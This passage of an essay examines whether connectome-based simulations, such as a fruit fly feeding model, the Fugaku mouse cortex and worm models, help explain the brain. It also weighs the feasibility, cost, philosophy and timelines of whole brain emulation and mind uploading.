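Some of the predictions were new. Earlier work had suggested that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to weak salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Real flies showed both effects. The team also predicted that silencing any one of six neurons would make flies less likely to extend the proboscis to water, and the prediction held for five of the six.

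This is the best evidence against Cobb's argument. Predicting what happens when somebody changes one part is half of what he means by understanding, and this simulation did that for a brain with about four thousand times as many neurons as the lobster's circuit. It also offered explanations. For example, one set of touch-sensing neurons in the antenna connects directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, yet hardly activates it. In the model, three other neurons block the signal and silencing them lets it through, though nobody had yet tried this in a fly.

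A larger brain, then, is not always harder to make predictions about, because much depends on the question. Marder wants to know the exact timing of a rhythm that the neurons generate by themselves, which depends heavily on their ion channels. Shiu and colleagues asked which neurons pass a signal from a sense organ to a muscle, and the wiring matters most for that.

The model does worst where the wiring matters less. Its neurons are silent until something drives them, so it cannot represent a neuron that works by quieting others that are already active. It also leaves out chemicals that spread beyond the synapse. A neuron called Usnea strongly affects feeding in real flies but had no role in the model, probably because it relies on slower chemical signals. Shiu and colleagues write that knowing the connections "constrains, but does not dictate" how a circuit works, and the crustacean stomach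 is one of their examples.

Cobb could still claim some credit for his approach, because the researchers used a small brain, a complete map and a model with almost no biological detail, which is much closer to his programme than to Markram's. Their tools are also improving. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes how the Janelia research campus, Google and their partners mapped a male fly's whole central nervous system in September 2026.

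### What did scale alone teach?

A year earlier, the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions had taken an approach like Markram's. They used Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, to simulate a mouse's whole cortex. The Allen Institute's *One of World’s Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) gives the size as almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, in 86 connected regions. Each neuron has hundreds of compartments, as in Blue Brain. The computer needed up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity, which is fast for a model of this kind.

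The institute's announcement says scientists can use the model to study how seizures spread or how Alzheimer's disease damages networks. It reports no discovery about either, or about how a healthy mouse's cortex works. The connections in the model cannot change with experience, it lacks the chemicals that adjust activity across whole networks, and its sensory input is crude. Anton Arkhipov, one of the leaders of the work, acknowledged to GeekWire in November 2025 that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate", and described the result as a matter of technical feasibility. He also thought a macaque's brain, with six billion neurons, would fit on the same machine.

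The makers of the Fugaku simulation learned that they could run a very large, detailed model, and roughly how much computing power that takes. Shiu and colleagues learned much more about an animal from a model with about one seventieth as many neurons, each far simpler. Size also seems to have added little to Blue Brain's last large model, which had 4.2 million neurons. The journal's assessment of *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II, Physiology and experimentation)* calls the results solid, but notes that a much smaller part of the model would probably have been enough to obtain them.

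Computers are no longer the main obstacle, at least for simpler models. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator that runs at a scale of 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain has. But nobody has measured all the synapses in a human brain, and Barsotti estimates that mapping them with current technology would take more than a thousand years.

### Patterns without ideas

Cobb has considered the possibility that the missing ideas will not come from people. In his 2025 conversation with Eagleman, he imagined putting all the connectome data into an AI system, which might solve the problem "without even telling us what the damn ideas are". He said Marder should do this with her lobster data if she wasn't already. The remark was half-serious, but it separates the two parts of his definition of understanding, prediction and explanation, because an AI system might accurately predict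 what changing a neuron would do without anyone learning why.

Researchers had already tried something similar on the crab's version of Marder's circuit. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (2020) used a neural network to work backwards from the rhythm to the combinations of 31 cell and synapse properties that could have produced it. The 2004 team had to simulate every circuit on a fixed grid, whereas this method estimates the whole range of possible combinations. The researchers then used the results to study how a change in one property can make up for a change in another. People still did the interpretation, so this use of AI is less alarming than what Cobb had in mind.

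Newer work on flies comes closer to it. Xu Yue (许悦, 2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* ("Scientists use brain map to predict a virtual fly's movements"), describes a model of the fly's visual system that a team from Janelia and Tübingen published in 2024. The team started with the connectome and trained the network to detect moving objects in videos. The network's predictions of individual neurons' activity then agreed with recordings from real flies. But before training could begin, the researchers had to guess that the circuit was for detecting motion, an idea that neither the wiring nor the AI provided. At a conference in November 2026, the Janelia researchers presented an extension of the approach to walking, with a simulated body attached.

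Training can also produce the right behaviour from the wrong brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) deliberately connected a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs. The researchers write that the exercise "teaches us nothing about either animal".

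## Could a brain be emulated or a mind uploaded?

In the Introduction to his book, Cobb calls uploading "far-fetched" but does not argue the point. He also discussed uploading with the podcast host Michael Shermer in May 2020. The notes to the episode, Skeptic's *Matthew Cobb — The Idea of the Brain*, list the topic but do not include his opinion.

People can object to uploading in principle, arguing that no technology could ever do it, or in practice, arguing that scientists lack the knowledge, tools or money. Cobb's materialism removes one objection of the first kind. If there is nothing in the mind beyond the brain, a complete copy of the brain would not leave out a soul. Materialism doesn't settle whether a software copy would be conscious, because some materialists think consciousness requires living tissue.

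Cobb told Eagleman that brains and machines are different orders of thing, and gave the example of a computer that cannot rewire itself when it loses its microphone. For emulation, this example raises a problem of feasibility rather than another objection of principle. An emulation would be software, so its simulated connections could change as often as the programmer liked, but the programmer would need to know the rules by which real connections change.

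### Copying without a theory

Supporters of emulation think it requires much less knowledge than Cobb says it does. *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), an Oxford University technical report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, described three steps: scanning a brain in fine detail, using software to translate the scan into a model of the neurons and their connections, and running the model on a computer. Sandberg later wrote that this requires understanding the component parts and how they interact, but not the brain as a whole.

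The enthusiasts who simulated the chip that Jonas and Kording studied, for example, needed to know what a transistor does, but they did not need a theory of Donkey Kong. Cobb's argument that a perfect simulation might explain nothing is therefore no argument against emulation, because its supporters want a copy of the brain, whether or not anyone understands it.

Sandberg and Bostrom considered several levels of detail that the copy might need and estimated the computing power that a human brain would require at each. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives three of these estimates, along with the range of years in which Sandberg and Bostrom expected a suitable machine to cost $1 million. The earlier year in each range is based on the price trend for supercomputers, and the later one on the trend for ordinary computers.

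| Level | What the computer keeps track of | Operations per second | Machine costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | When each neuron fires and how it affects others | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| Metabolome | The concentrations of chemicals as well | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |

Shiu and colleagues' fly model is a simple version of the spiking network, and Blue Brain worked at roughly the level of electrophysiology. Simulating the metabolome takes ten million times as much computing as simulating the spiking network. But the more detailed the model, the less the modeller has to understand. A modeller who simulates every ion channel needs a huge number of fairly simple facts, while one who replaces the neuron with a short equation must already know which of its features matter. Sandberg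 and Bostrom thought an emulation would probably have to include at least the electrical and chemical activity at synapses.

Critics can reply that without understanding the brain, nobody knows which details to keep. The chip enthusiasts knew because engineers had designed the chip so that only each transistor's on-or-off state mattered, but nobody designed neurons that way. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student who builds AI tools for mapping brains, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that researchers disagree on what "good enough" means. Some think recordings of brain activity would be enough, while others insist on biophysical accuracy. Even a sympathetic forum memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, calls a perfect scan useless without a working model of how the parts function.

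Supporters could find the right level of detail by trial and error. They could emulate a small animal, compare the emulation with living animals, and keep adding detail until it stopped making a difference. This is sensible and does not require a theory of the whole brain, but it needs a reliable way to tell whether the copy is right.

A model that reproduces a brain's behaviour may not work the way the brain does. Cobb told Eagleman about small neural networks from the 1980s that learned the past tenses of English verbs and made the same mistakes as children, such as "goed". Francis Crick was impressed, but he complained to their makers that the networks learned by sending signals backwards through their connections, which brains do not do. Similarly, very different model circuits can produce the rhythm of the lobster's stomach, but they may react differently when disturbed.

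A copy of a person would be even harder to check. Friends could talk to it for an afternoon and notice nothing wrong, even if it would react quite differently from the original to grief or a sleepless night. If the scan had destroyed the brain, nobody could compare the copy with the original. With a theory of the brain, testers would at least know where to look. The critics' reply therefore shows that emulation would be harder and riskier, particularly for the first human customers, but not that it is impossible.

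### Would the copy be you?

Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, argued for uploading in an essay that the Taipei Times printed in 2019. He wrote that no law of physics prevents it and that so much interest and effort make it seem inevitable, though working out the details might take centuries.

Graziano asks readers to imagine a clinic that scans them perfectly and leaves them unharmed. The simulated person wakes in a virtual apartment, remembers paying for the scan and is delighted that it worked. The biological person drives home, still mortal, and thinks it was a waste of money. Graziano compares this to the letter Y, where the stem is the life before the scan and each branch is equally a continuation of it.

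The Y accurately shows who remembers what, but it doesn't show that the person who paid has escaped death. One can accept every fact in the story and still say that the simulation is a new person with somebody else's memories. After the scan there are two people with separate experiences, and one of them will still die. If the clinic destroyed the brain during scanning, no original would be left to go home, but it's hard to see why killing the customer would make the copy the same person. More neuroscience would not settle this, because the two sides could agree on every fact that an experiment could test.

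In *Everything and More*, Eric Mandelbaum (2022) doubts that the copy would be complete. A wiring diagram leaves out hormones, electrical connections between neurons, and neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine, which change how neurons respond. Neuromodulators affect every neuron and synapse even in the worm *C. elegans*, and they can switch a whole circuit on or off. A drug can quickly make someone sleepy, calm or excited, probably without altering any connections. Two brains with identical wiring could therefore be in very different states of mind.

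This is a good argument against uploading a mind from a connectome alone. It is weaker against Sandberg and Bostrom, whose more detailed levels of emulation include much of the missing chemistry. Mandelbaum replies that the extra detail takes away emulation's main attraction, which was that it seemed to need less knowledge than other routes to the same goals. Each finer level needs more measurements, and he thinks a copy that had to be accurate molecule by molecule would be out of reach even in the medium to long term.

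Mandelbaum also asks whether the copy would feel anything, and the answer depends on which theory of consciousness is right. In one leading theory, a mental state is conscious when the mind has a further thought about it. In another, it is conscious when many parts of the mind, such as speech and reasoning, can use it. Software could in principle satisfy either condition. But Ned Block defends a biological theory, in which consciousness depends on the particular machinery of living brains. If he is right, a simulation could reproduce a person's behavior perfectly without feeling anything.

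Some of Block's evidence comes from experiments in which people glimpse twelve letters in three rows and can name only three or four. But if a cue picks out one row just after the letters vanish, they can name the letters in that row, whichever row it is. Block infers that they consciously saw all twelve, so being conscious of something cannot just mean being able to report it. Others dispute that interpretation. Mandelbaum says that nobody has ruled out the biological theory, not that it is true.

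He also argues that an upload without feelings might be useless even as a worker, because wanting something seems to involve feeling, and without wants it would have no reason to act. But an upload that did nothing would not behave like the original brain, so it would be a failed emulation whether or not it was conscious.

### What a map would cost

In his review of Cobb's book, Marsh notes that a map of 25,000 neurons, covering part of a fruit fly's brain, cost $40 million and took 12 years. That is $1,600 a neuron. At the same price, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost about $138 trillion, which is more than the world economy produces in a year.

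The sum illustrates the difference in scale, but it is a poor forecast because the price per neuron is falling. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for a mouse's 70 million neurons. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to correct the software's tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. That is about $100–300 a neuron, or roughly $9–26 trillion for a human brain at that rate.

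More than 95 per cent of that money would go on proofreading, which better software could take over. If software did all the proofreading for free, imaging a human brain at the mouse price would cost about $250–370 billion. The cost would probably be higher, because a human brain has more tissue per neuron than a mouse's and microscopes have to image all of it. Each customer would also need a separate scan. The money would pay only for the map, which somebody would still have to turn into a working model.

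### Worms that do not work and a fly that walks

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and was mapped in 1986, so it is a good test of how much such a map helps researchers simulate an animal. A worm researcher's essay, *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* (2025), lists attempts at the University of Oregon in about 1997, at Sony a year later, in Hiroshima in about 2004 and by the OpenWorm project in the early 2010s. None produced a complete working simulation. David Dalrymple had written that he would be extremely surprised if the problem were still unsolved in 2020. A Chinese model from 2024 covers 136 of the neurons, but it can only zigzag forwards and does not learn.

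Davy Deng, a doctoral student working on the worm at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that these failures show a wiring diagram does not contain enough information to simulate a brain. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and images of activity throughout the animal as it behaves. Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* acknowledges researchers are not much closer to simulating a whole brain than in the 2010s, but expects much better data and tools to change that.

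The work on the worm is evidence against being able to upload a mind from its wiring alone. It is weaker evidence about what a well-equipped effort could do, because so few people have tried. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Their team includes Philip Shiu, who led the work on the fly model, and Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the Fugaku mouse simulation.

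*The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* says an emulation requires recordings of brain activity, a reconstruction of the wiring, and a digital model. A preserved brain has no activity to record, so anyone hoping to upload a dead person would have to infer how the neurons behaved from their structure, using what researchers had learned from living brains. A short summary by the same team, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), presents emulation as a tool for studying disease and cognition.

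A company called Eon has made much bolder claims. In early 2026 it released a video of a simulated brain controlling the body of a virtual fly. Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading* says the brain has about 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Eon says the firing of its virtual neurons matches a real fly's with 95 per cent accuracy. TBPN's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026) reports that the company is raising money to move on to mice and eventually humans.

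Shiu and colleagues also got 95 per cent in their proboscis experiment. If Eon's figure comes from that experiment, it does not measure how closely the firing of neurons across the simulated brain matches that in a real fly's.

The walking is also weak evidence, because Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues' virtual fly walked realistically with a worm's wiring. Judging Eon's fly would require knowing how much of its movement comes from the simulated neurons and how much from the software that links them to the body.

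Even a fly that passed that test might not be an upload of any particular fly. A better experiment would be to teach some flies to avoid a smell and others to approach it, map their brains, and see whether each emulation behaved like the fly it came from. That would test whether the scan had captured something an individual had learned, which a person paying for an upload would care about most.

### How soon?

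Alex Wissner-Gross, Eon's co-founder, told TBPN in March 2026 that minds would migrate to the cloud in 5 to 10 years. His forecast warrants caution because he has a company to finance and Markram's similar ten-year promise failed. In 2014, Sandberg estimated a 50 per cent chance of whole-brain emulation by 2064, according to Mandelbaum. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says that scientists now consider human emulation a matter of "when, not if", but probably a few decades away. According to Georgia Tech's explainer, mapping the brain could take a few decades, and putting the map into a computer would not accomplish much by itself.

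Cobb's "work of centuries" is much longer than most of these estimates but close to what Graziano allows, even though Graziano thinks uploading is inevitable. But Cobb is talking about understanding the brain, while Graziano is talking about copying a person. If somebody emulated a human brain in 2064, Cobb could still be right, because the emulation might be as hard to understand as the brain. It would be much easier to study, however, because researchers could record every simulated neuron, change one and run the same moment again, which they cannot do with a living brain. A successful emulation would therefore probably shorten the time needed to understand the brain.
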